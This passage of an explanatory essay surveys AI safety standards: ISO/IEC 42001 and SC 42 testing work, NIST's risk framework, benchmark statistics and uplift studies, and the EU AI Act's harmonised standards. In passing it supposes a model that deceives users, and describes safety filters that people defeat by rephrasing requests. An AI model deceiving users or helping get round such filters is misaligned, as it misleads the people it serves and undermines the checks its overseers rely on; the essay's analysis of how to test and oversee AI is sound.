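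OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 later replaced, directly targeted workplace safety, and its results look better. Using injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel estimated in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024) that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 percent. They followed workplaces over time and compared them with uncertified ones, which addresses much of the selection problem that weakens the figures for Cyber Essentials. But they could not assign certificates at random, so a factory that had just hired a better safety manager might have improved without certification.

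An earlier review by Lynda Robson and colleagues, *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), was more cautious. It covered studies of voluntary and compulsory workplace safety management systems. Most results were favourable, but the studies were few and generally weak, and the reviewers declined to recommend for or against such systems.

Some certified workplaces also did far worse than the average. In August 2012 a clothing factory in Karachi, Ali Enterprises, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but an auditor could notice a locked exit without foreseeing arson.

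Such failures may occur because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

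A company seeking a 42001 certificate also picks and pays its certifier, so the certifier has an interest in keeping the customer even with the ban on consulting. Repeating an audit would probably be less informative than in Gujarat, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate but not about a smoke reading.

The result for OHSAS 18001 is encouraging but may not carry over to AI. Safety managers know how to prevent many common injuries, for example by putting a guard on a saw. A management system helps mainly by making sure that someone takes these precautions. An AI company can follow every step of ISO/IEC 42001, discover that its model sometimes deceives users, and find that nobody has a reliable remedy. It may not learn about the harm at all, since chatbot users have no equivalent of a workplace accident book.

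### Durable rules or paperwork

Supporters of management standards can point to how well 42001 has aged. SC 42 approved the project two years before ChatGPT came out, and the standard's requirements apply to chatbots and agents without amendment. If the committee had fixed a safety test in 2020, it would probably have designed the test for image classifiers. The committee's more technical documents have needed more updating. In June 2026 ISO listed three of them for revision, on measuring classifiers, on models of AI quality and on evaluating that quality, though all had first appeared between 2022 and 2024. The vocabulary had two amendments under way.

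The basic duties are also useful. AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, had no system for following up accident reports, and an auditor applying a standard like 42001 should have noticed that. A company that does not know which AI systems it runs cannot test them, even if good tests exist.

Critics reply that ISO/IEC 42001 ages well because it leaves the hard questions to the company. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. They argue that it governs how a company manages information, whereas AI rules also have to govern how a deployed model behaves, and a model can respond to new prompts in ways that nobody examined at certification. They propose giving each system a machine-readable label with measurements of bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Buyers would learn more about the product, but someone would still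 have to show that the measurements are valid.

Both sides are mostly describing the standard's generality, which makes it a sensible way for a company to manage its own work but a poor basis for a customer's decision about a particular model. It is too early to use certification to 42001 as a criterion if the aim is to reduce harm. Researchers could test whether certification does so, much as they tested OHSAS 18001, if they had comparable records of AI incidents. SC 42 has a project on what an incident report should contain, but in June 2026 the project was still at the first stage after approval.

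### Testing, generative AI and agents

SC 42 is now trying to write the tests it could not write in 2019, mainly through a series called ISO/IEC 42119. The 2025 overview explains how existing software-testing standards apply to AI. By June 2026, a part on verification and validation had reached its final vote, and two other parts had only just entered the work programme. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The project dates from April 2025, so on a normal 36-month schedule Part 7 would appear in 2028.

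Part 8, which Singapore proposed, covers generative AI. The committee discussed it in Singapore in April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. It aims to make test results reproducible and comparable between laboratories. That would be progress, but it would not show that the tests are valid. Its scope is also narrow. According to ISO, it applies to systems that take a text prompt and return text, so it would not cover an agent that books flights or changes files.

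Both parts will be Technical Specifications rather than full standards. Separate guidance on the risks of generative AI, which was at the committee-draft stage, will also be a Technical Specification. This seems the right choice, because a laboratory can use a Technical Specification and report where it fails, and the committee can revise it before governments write it into law.

No title on ISO's June 2026 list mentions agents. The committee's working group on terminology has been discussing what "agentic AI" means, according to the newsletter writer Potter. In the 2025 business plan, another group expected to identify possible projects on agents within three years, and a third put a "potential AGI related topic" more than five years away. The plan also put work on testing systems that keep learning after release more than five years away. NIST notes that developers sometimes create technical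 protocols for agents outside the formal standards bodies.

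## NIST and the question of which AI topics are ready, 2019 to 2026

While SC 42 was working out how to write tests for AI, NIST was trying to decide which AI topics were ready for a standard. It published its first plan for federal work on AI standards in August 2019. Congress then told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which came out in January 2023. In 2024 it published a second plan, which ranked topics by how ready they were. Since then NIST has mostly published drafts on how to evaluate AI systems, and its centre for this work has changed its name twice.

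### A risk framework without a required level of safety

The AI Risk Management Framework is structured much like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that uses a program to block fraudulent payments would make a manager responsible for it (govern), work out which customers it could harm (map), test how often it is wrong (measure), and decide what to do about the errors (manage).

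One of the outcomes under "measure" is that the organization has shown the system to be safe, with no more remaining risk than its "risk tolerance" allows. Each organization sets its own tolerance. Suppose the program blocks 2 percent of genuine payments. A bank that tolerates 3 percent can keep using it and a bank that tolerates 1 percent has to improve it, but both are following the framework.

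NIST set no limit itself, for much the same reasons as in the Cybersecurity Framework. The uses of AI varied too much, and experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure the risk. But organizations did not necessarily know how to choose a limit either, and NIST wrote in its 2024 plan that choosing one needed more foundational work.

NIST promised to study whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and to review it formally by 2028. A January 2026 NIST report outlines a possible way to check whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as minimizing harm. Hardly anyone did this for older computer security and software standards, so even a rough attempt would be useful.

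### Ranking topics by readiness

NIST ranked topics in its 2024 plan, AI 100-5, by four criteria to avoid standards that get ahead of the science. The criteria were whether experts saw a clear need for an international standard, whether worldwide participation would improve the result, whether having the standard soon would make a large difference, and whether the necessary science existed or could be developed.

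Only the last of these criteria is about evidence, so urgency could push a topic up the ranking. NIST applied them by judgement and admitted that the field needed a more rigorous way to assess readiness. It called the top tier "urgently needed and ready for standardization", but a topic could qualify even if the science was strong for only one part of it. The table shows how uneven the eight topics in this tier were.

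| Topic | More mature parts | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Basic concepts in ISO/IEC 22989 | Agreed terms for generative AI and red teaming |
| Measurement and testing | General methods, such as showing that a test is valid; tests for bias | Red teaming, effects on people in realistic settings, whether mitigations work |
| Origins of digital content | Recording a file's history in its metadata | Watermarks, detection of AI-generated content |
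| Risk management | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | How to set risk tolerances |
| Security and privacy | Ordinary cybersecurity practices | Standards for defences against attacks specific to AI |
| Transparency between companies | Standard summaries of models and datasets | Ways for users to report problems to developers |
| Training data | Data quality and management | Newer kinds of dataset and system |
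| Incident response | Definitions of an incident, lessons from cybersecurity | Which responses suit which incidents |

The second tier contains topics that needed more scientific work or had to wait for other standards. Researchers did not yet know enough about how to measure the energy that AI models use. Conformity assessment and shared test datasets had to wait until committees had agreed on what to assess and how to test it. The third tier contains the topics that needed the most basic research, which are techniques for explaining a model's outputs and ways of combining people and AI to make good decisions.

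The entry on testing matters most for safety. NIST put testing as a whole in the top tier, but it listed measuring how well mitigations work and hold up among the parts that might need more research. A mitigation is anything a developer does to reduce a risk, such as adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter might stop 95 of 100 dangerous requests in a test, but far fewer once people learn to rephrase them. A standard that required such a filter in 2024 would have been a premature criterion.

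NIST wanted AI standards to be based on performance and defended process frameworks as a stopgap, but it set no date or condition for replacing them. It reissued the plan in April 2025 with minor editorial changes, so the ranking of which topics are ready still reflects the science of mid-2024.

### Zero drafts

NIST is also trying to speed up the standards committees. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed texts that a standards body can use as the starting point for a new standard. NIST collects suggestions for topics, publishes an outline, writes a draft, revises it after public comments and submits it as a proposal. Under the usual ISO and IEC procedure, most outsiders can comment only at the enquiry stage, when the text is nearly finished.

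The pilot covers two topics. The first is what developers should publish about their models and datasets, a subject NIST had already judged fairly mature. NIST released a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The second is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for which NIST's project page still had only an outline at the end of July 2026.

NIST's *Outline* (2025) says the field is "developing too rapidly" for a standard on specific methods. NIST instead wants to define the main terms and help organizations choose their own methods. Verification, for example, checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. If a shop orders a chatbot that must reply in Spanish within two seconds, a Spanish speaker with a stopwatch can verify it. To validate it, the shop has to find out whether it solves customers'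 problems.

The developer of a general-purpose model knows it well but usually doesn't know how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know their own use but not the model. NIST also expects that evaluators will never be completely certain about some properties of systems built on large language models and won't be able to turn every objective into a testable criterion. Results also go out of date because the systems and their surroundings change.

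NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the text than any other contributor. If SC 42 approved the project at the start of 2027, the normal 36-month limit would require a final vote by the end of 2029, though a well-prepared draft could reach that vote sooner.

Britain used a faster route in 2000, when its security code went straight to an international vote. A zero draft still goes through the working group, where experts can remove a weak criterion. A committee given a complete text may edit the wording without asking whether the subject is ready. This risk is small for the testing draft because NIST does not intend to include specific methods. Without them, however, the standard will not provide a way to judge whether a model is safe enough.

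### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

NIST does much of its evaluation work through a small centre whose purpose has changed since 2025. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024, updated January 2025), the institute published "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms". Its main draft advised developers on the danger that people would deliberately misuse their models.

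In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. In March 2026 its focus areas included spreading American AI through the economy, promoting it abroad and tracking competition with China, according to a presentation by NIST (2026).

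The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects a change in the government's vocabulary. President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but not statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the administration's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

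NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI topic page with a new title, last updated the day after the order. The centre was using its new name by 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. NIST also started a new numbering series, and in November it published a draft on attacks against machine learning as SP 2400-102, with a section on "Agentic SI" (NIST (2026)).

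The change gives no information about what the systems can do. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond any human's, but NIST relabelled its work without anyone having to show that a system met that description. The order defines SI as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes a simple program that recommends films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

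The new wording could cause trouble in standards work. NIST put terminology in its top tier because so many other standards depend on it. It now writes its guidance in terms that SC 42 does not use, even though it is preparing drafts to send to SC 42. Someone will have to translate between the two sets of terms, and foreign readers may assume that a document about "SI" applies only to a few very advanced systems.

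The changes to the centre's mandate probably matter more than the changes to its name. The centre says on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that it will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include bias, although NIST thought in 2024 that the science of testing for it was relatively mature.

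The centre has also committed to helping ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and to opposing burdensome foreign regulation. The 2024 plan, which NIST has not withdrawn, says that countries are more likely to adopt a standard they see as neutral. Cryptographers became suspicious of sound work by NIST after they learned about the NSA's role in a bad standard. Other countries could likewise doubt a good American test method if they believe it is meant to help American companies, so NIST will need to publish its reasons and data.

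### Guidance on benchmarks

The most detailed of the newer drafts is NIST's AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which came out in January 2026. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program gives to a model and then scores. The draft says evaluators should decide what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that fits, run it carefully, and report the results so that others can understand them. NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging, and when benchmarks are more useful than other kinds of tests.

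The announcement says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", a more cautious description than the top-tier ranking of 18 months earlier. The 2024 plan had also said that one part of the subject, showing that a test is valid, had a good scientific basis. Elsewhere, NIST lists how evaluators can do this as an open question. Its example is a benchmark that measures how many maths problems a model answers correctly, which people cite as proof that the model can reason mathematically.

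Researchers have made more progress on the statistics. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80 percent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the model's score on the whole set is probably between about 74 and 86 percent.

Asking every question ten times does not narrow this range if the model gets the same questions right every time. With 1,600 correct answers out of 2,000, the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.9 points, but the extra 1,800 answers contain no new information about the subject, so the real uncertainty is still 2.8 points.

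A companion report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that account for differences between questions. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly about 80 percent of the time, and one of difficulty 2 about 35 percent of the time. NIST applied this approach to the results of 22 AI models on three common benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, though it cannot show whether the benchmarks contain the right questions.

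### What ten governments agree on

Other governments are working on the same problem. In November 2024, NIST's centre founded a network for AI measurement with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on a list of practices for automated evaluations, which they published in February 2026 along with the questions they had not settled. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

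The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) followed this in July with a longer best-practice document. It covers designing a test, writing and debugging its code, running it and tracking the results. It also covers elicitation, which means trying different prompts and tools to find out the most a model can do. Without elicitation, an evaluator may report that a model can't do something when it only needed better instructions.

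The network limited the document to automated evaluations, in which another language model often marks the answers. This makes it easy to test many models in the same way, but the marker's mistakes can outnumber the real cases of a rare hazard. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and the marker flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the safe ones. The measured rate of dangerous answers will be 6.7 percent (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), more than three times the true rate. The evaluator needs people to check a sample of the marking before anyone can use such a figure as a criterion.

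### Custom evaluations and tests with people

A benchmark cannot show how a system will work in a particular hospital or bank. To address this, NIST released a draft in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which describes a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organization's own goals. The evaluator combines a set of "events", as in a decathlon, to collect data on each concept of interest. A hospital might combine a test on old patient records with a trial in which nurses use the system.

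The method suits a customer deciding whether to buy a system. It is less useful for comparing products, since two hospitals may choose different events and limits. NIST was still asking in August whether its definitions of testing and validation were right. Its 2024 plan had cited a forthcoming document with the same number, AI 200-2, as part of the research that made testing ready for standards.

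In November NIST turned to a harder kind of test with a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift matters for safety because a model that scores well on biology questions may or may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Measuring it is close to evaluating effects on people in realistic settings, which the 2024 plan described as an area that might need more work.

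Evaluators usually measure uplift with a randomized experiment, which needs many participants. Suppose 12 of 40 beginners complete a laboratory task with AI and 8 of 40 complete it without. The apparent uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9 to 29 points, so the AI might have had no effect or even lowered the success rate. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 570 people in each group, and the developer might release a better model before they had all finished.

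Evaluators also have to decide what "without AI" means. If the comparison group can use a search engine that writes AI summaries, the measured uplift will be smaller. Evaluators cannot ethically test real weapons tasks, so they have to use harmless substitutes, which again raises the question of whether the test is valid. A regulator that set a maximum uplift today would be doing so before evaluators had agreed on how to measure uplift.

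### Monitoring after release

Every method so far tests a system under controlled conditions. To find out whether it harms people in ordinary use, someone has to monitor it after release, as Australia's registry did for artificial hips. CAISI held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research on this kind of monitoring. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. It sorts monitoring into categories, lists gaps, barriers and open questions for each, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

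According to NIST, the centre has since published a short guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. The guide should help a laboratory whose model misbehaves in a test, but it is not a substitute for records of harm to the public. Without such records, NIST cannot tell whether organizations that follow its risk framework cause less harm than those that do not.

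## European standards for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

NIST can leave the hardest questions open because its framework is voluntary. The European Union has less freedom to do so, because companies must obey its AI Act, which relies on technical standards for its details. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its detailed duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices, and others are used for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or detecting cheating in exams.

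The Act requires the "provider", the company that puts such a system on the market, to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, and keep technical documents and logs. The provider must also give customers clear instructions, make sure people can oversee the system, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Like other EU product laws since 1985, the Act states these "essential requirements" as results and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards.

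### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard takes legal effect only after the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. It then creates a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's guidance, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and an inspector thinks the program's logs record too little. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, the inspector has to show that the logs still break the law. Otherwise, the company has to show that the logs comply with the law.

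The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, and an annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The same company could be presumed to comply on logging and still have to prove that its program ranks people accurately. It may also ignore the standards and show compliance another way, though this will probably cost more.

The presumption of conformity assigns the burden of proof, so it adds no evidence that a system is safe. If a committee writes a premature criterion and the Commission cites it, authorities have to accept it until someone can prove that a particular system breaks the law. That may be difficult if nobody can yet measure the harm well.

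### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began writing for a law whose wording could still change. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It allowed 23 months, until April 2025, although the average European standard takes six years.

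The committee missed its deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

The drafts were late and also had basic problems. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. The main unresolved issues were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

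In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work adopted two measures that they hoped would deliver the standards by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the usual formal vote if national members approved it at the enquiry stage.

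Both measures save time by giving others less influence over the text. The working groups see the small group's drafts only for information and final comments. Without a formal vote, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. A hospital could point out that a proposed test doesn't work on medical scanners, and the committee could agree and still publish the test unchanged. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard, but only if it noticed the fault or agreed with the hospital.

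CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns by saying that the enquiry remains open to everyone, that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication. An imperfect first edition is defensible if the revision does follow. But companies will have built their systems around the first edition by the time the second is published, and the Commission will have to assess and cite the second separately.

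### The new dates

Lawmakers also delayed the rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, would have tied the start of these rules to the availability of standards. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason for the delay but sets fixed dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first of the old dates.

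With fixed dates, providers may have to comply before the standards are ready. Making the dates depend on the standards would probably have been worse, because any delay in a private committee could have postponed the law, and companies with experts on the committee would have had a reason to work slowly.

The schedule is tight, but the standards could still arrive in time. Slovenia's standards body listed the draft of the first AI Act standard in January 2026, and the Commission cited the final text nine and a half months later. In July, the same body listed two CEN drafts, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity. At the same pace, the Commission would cite them in April 2027, leaving providers less than eight months to adapt their systems. Drafts that reach the enquiry stage later would leave providers less time or none.

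### What EN 18286 requires

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, almost three and a half years after the original request. The standard seems to have gone through a formal vote despite the shortcut, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that one closed in June. No other AI Act standard appears to have been cited in the Journal by early December.

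Under the October 2025 draft of the standard, the provider lists the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and writes a strategy for meeting them. For each essential requirement, it chooses a cited harmonised standard, a specification from the Commission, another standard, its own solution, or some combination. As an example of an in-house solution, the draft describes a company that bases the design of its AI fall detectors on a thorough study of the risks.

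Managers must adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities. Other clauses cover staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers and changes to the system. After sale, the provider must monitor its systems and report serious incidents, such as a death, major disruption to critical infrastructure or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights.

The draft of EN 18286 uses "quality" to mean compliance with the law, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. A hiring program that pleases employers by rejecting everyone over 50 would be good by the ISO 9001 measure but bad under the draft.

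The criteria in EN 18286 are mostly about process, as in ISO/IEC 42001, and the provider sets its own quality objectives. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, helped write the standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes how the standard turns legal duties into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can verify these processes, but nobody has yet shown that companies that follow them sell safer systems.

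The draft of EN 18286 fits badly with one item on the checklist that the European Commission uses to review standards. Under that item, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but the draft has a clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission had a legal reason to accept this, because the Act itself requires a quality management system. Still, the committee finished the part of the request that depended least on measuring AI, as SC 42 had done with ISO/IEC 42001.

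EN 18286 also refers to standards that are not ready. The draft took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from a separate European standard on risk management, which was then still a working draft. A provider that follows EN 18286 today has to find its own solutions for accuracy, data and human oversight. Small and medium-sized companies may not need all of EN 18286, because the 2026 amendments let them set up a simplified quality management system. Previously only microenterprises could do so.

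A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission announced in November 2026, may therefore help providers comply with the AI Act, although it does not support that Act directly.

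### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, and CEN can adopt an ISO text in full. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 but judged it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had also raised doubts about ISO's other AI texts in questions that the European Commission (2025) answered that January. It cited reports by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. According to the Observatory, the researchers had found important parts of the international work out of line with the Act.

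Different definitions of risk can lead a company to act differently. Suppose a company sells cities a program that looks for fraudulent benefit claims, and the program wrongly stops payments to 50 families a year. Under its contract, the company pays the city €200 for each error, or €10,000 a year, out of annual sales of €500,000. If the company defines risk by the effect on its own objectives, as in ISO's general guide to risk management, these errors are a minor cost of doing business.

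The draft of EN 18286 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and counts interference with people's fundamental rights as harm. To judge the severity of such harm, the provider must consider how many people it affects, whether they include children, and whether it is reversible. Errors that left fifty families without money for food would therefore rank near the top of the provider's list of risks, even if they cost the provider little.

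The European definition is closer to the purpose of a safety law, but it is harder to apply. The draft does not require a number for severity, so two providers could rank the same 50 families differently. It suggests consulting affected people and independent experts, but the annex on how to do this is only informative, so providers can skip it. In practice, the two standards differ less than their definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 separately requires companies to assess effects on people.

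### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The Act gives no figures for these levels. It requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers knew the existing ones were inadequate.

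Even choosing a measure is difficult. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 20 cheat. The table compares a program that never accuses anyone with one that watches students through their webcams.

| | Accuses nobody | Watches students |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught, out of 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Honest students accused, out of 980 | 0 | 49 |
| Correct decisions | 98% | 94.7% |

The useless program is more accurate in the ordinary sense. A standard could avoid this misleading result by requiring the provider to report separately how many cheats the program catches and how many honest students it accuses. But three-quarters of the students whom the second program accuses are innocent, and no measurement can settle whether that is an appropriate level of accuracy. That depends partly on what the university does next. An automatic fail would seriously harm the innocent students, but a teacher who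 reviewed the recordings might clear most of them.

Robustness means the system keeps working when conditions change. If the program wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest students in bright rooms and 12 percent in dim ones, a test in a bright office will miss the higher error rate. The committee could require a test in poor light, but students also wear glasses, look away to think, and have disabilities that affect how they move. Each added test makes the standard longer but doesn't show that the standard covers the conditions that matter.

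A committee writing for every high-risk system cannot work out the details for each use. It can instead require the provider to choose suitable measures, justify them, test under the expected conditions and publish the results. Such a standard can apply to both an exam monitor and a medical scanner, but it is vague enough to let a provider choose easy tests and a generous limit.

Under the Commission's own checklist, a standard should also be precise enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance with the law. A rule that lets each provider pick its own tests would be unlikely to meet these requirements, which helps explain why the level of technical detail was a main issue in the 2025 review. However, the committee could satisfy the checklist with a precise pass mark that has little to do with harm. If it limited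 false accusations to 1 percent, for example, anyone could check compliance. By the rule of three, testing about 300 honest students without a false accusation would be enough. But the committee would still need a reason for choosing 1 percent, and evidence that the result holds for students unlike those in the test.

Narrower standards would make both tasks easier, because a committee working on a single product can study how that product fails and what its failures cause. The 2026 amendments call for further standards for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, but not for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and exams. The new standards are supposed to build on cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

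### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official figures on members' employers. It pointed to a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

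Both could be right. If 48 of 100 experts worked for companies and spent ten hours a week on standards, while the other 52 spent two, the company experts would be a minority but provide 82 percent of the working time. The survey's categories may also hide some company influence, since an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The Observatory wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

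Outsiders cannot check who employs the experts on JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee writing the standards, because its online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. The public can follow the work through JTC 21's website and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers.

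The Commission defended industry's role, saying that technical standards require industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That is a good reason not to adopt those rules, but publishing the names of the experts' employers would exclude nobody. On disclosing the standards groups' membership or work, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed.

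Small businesses and civil society have some influence in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including those for AI. But such groups struggle with the cost of taking part in projects that last for years.

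The legal dispute is about how early the public should be able to see work on the standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants.

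The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions for doing so.

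Minutes also help reviewers judge the evidence behind a criterion. If a standard permits a 5 percent error rate, a later reviewer needs to know whether the figure came from a study, from what existing products could achieve, or from a compromise. The NSA did not explain the seeds it supplied for NIST's elliptic curves, which caused more than two decades of suspicion until Anthropic traced them in 2026 to an ordinary random number generator.

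### If the standards are late or inadequate

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance for use until the standards were finished. Common specifications might be faster to produce because they do not need consensus among national standards bodies. But the Commission would face the same shortage of valid tests, with less help from the engineers who build the systems.

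A bad standard can also lose its legal effect after citation. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The EU can therefore respond to new evidence without waiting for the committee, though providers that relied on the standard would suddenly have to show compliance in some other way.

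The Commission's October 2026 proposal to shorten standard-setting from six years to four would help with future requests. A four-year project starting in May 2023 would finish in May 2027, before the high-risk rules apply, while a six-year project would finish in May 2029, after both new dates. But a faster procedure would not produce the research that a good robustness test needs, and JTC 21 would have less time to wait for it.

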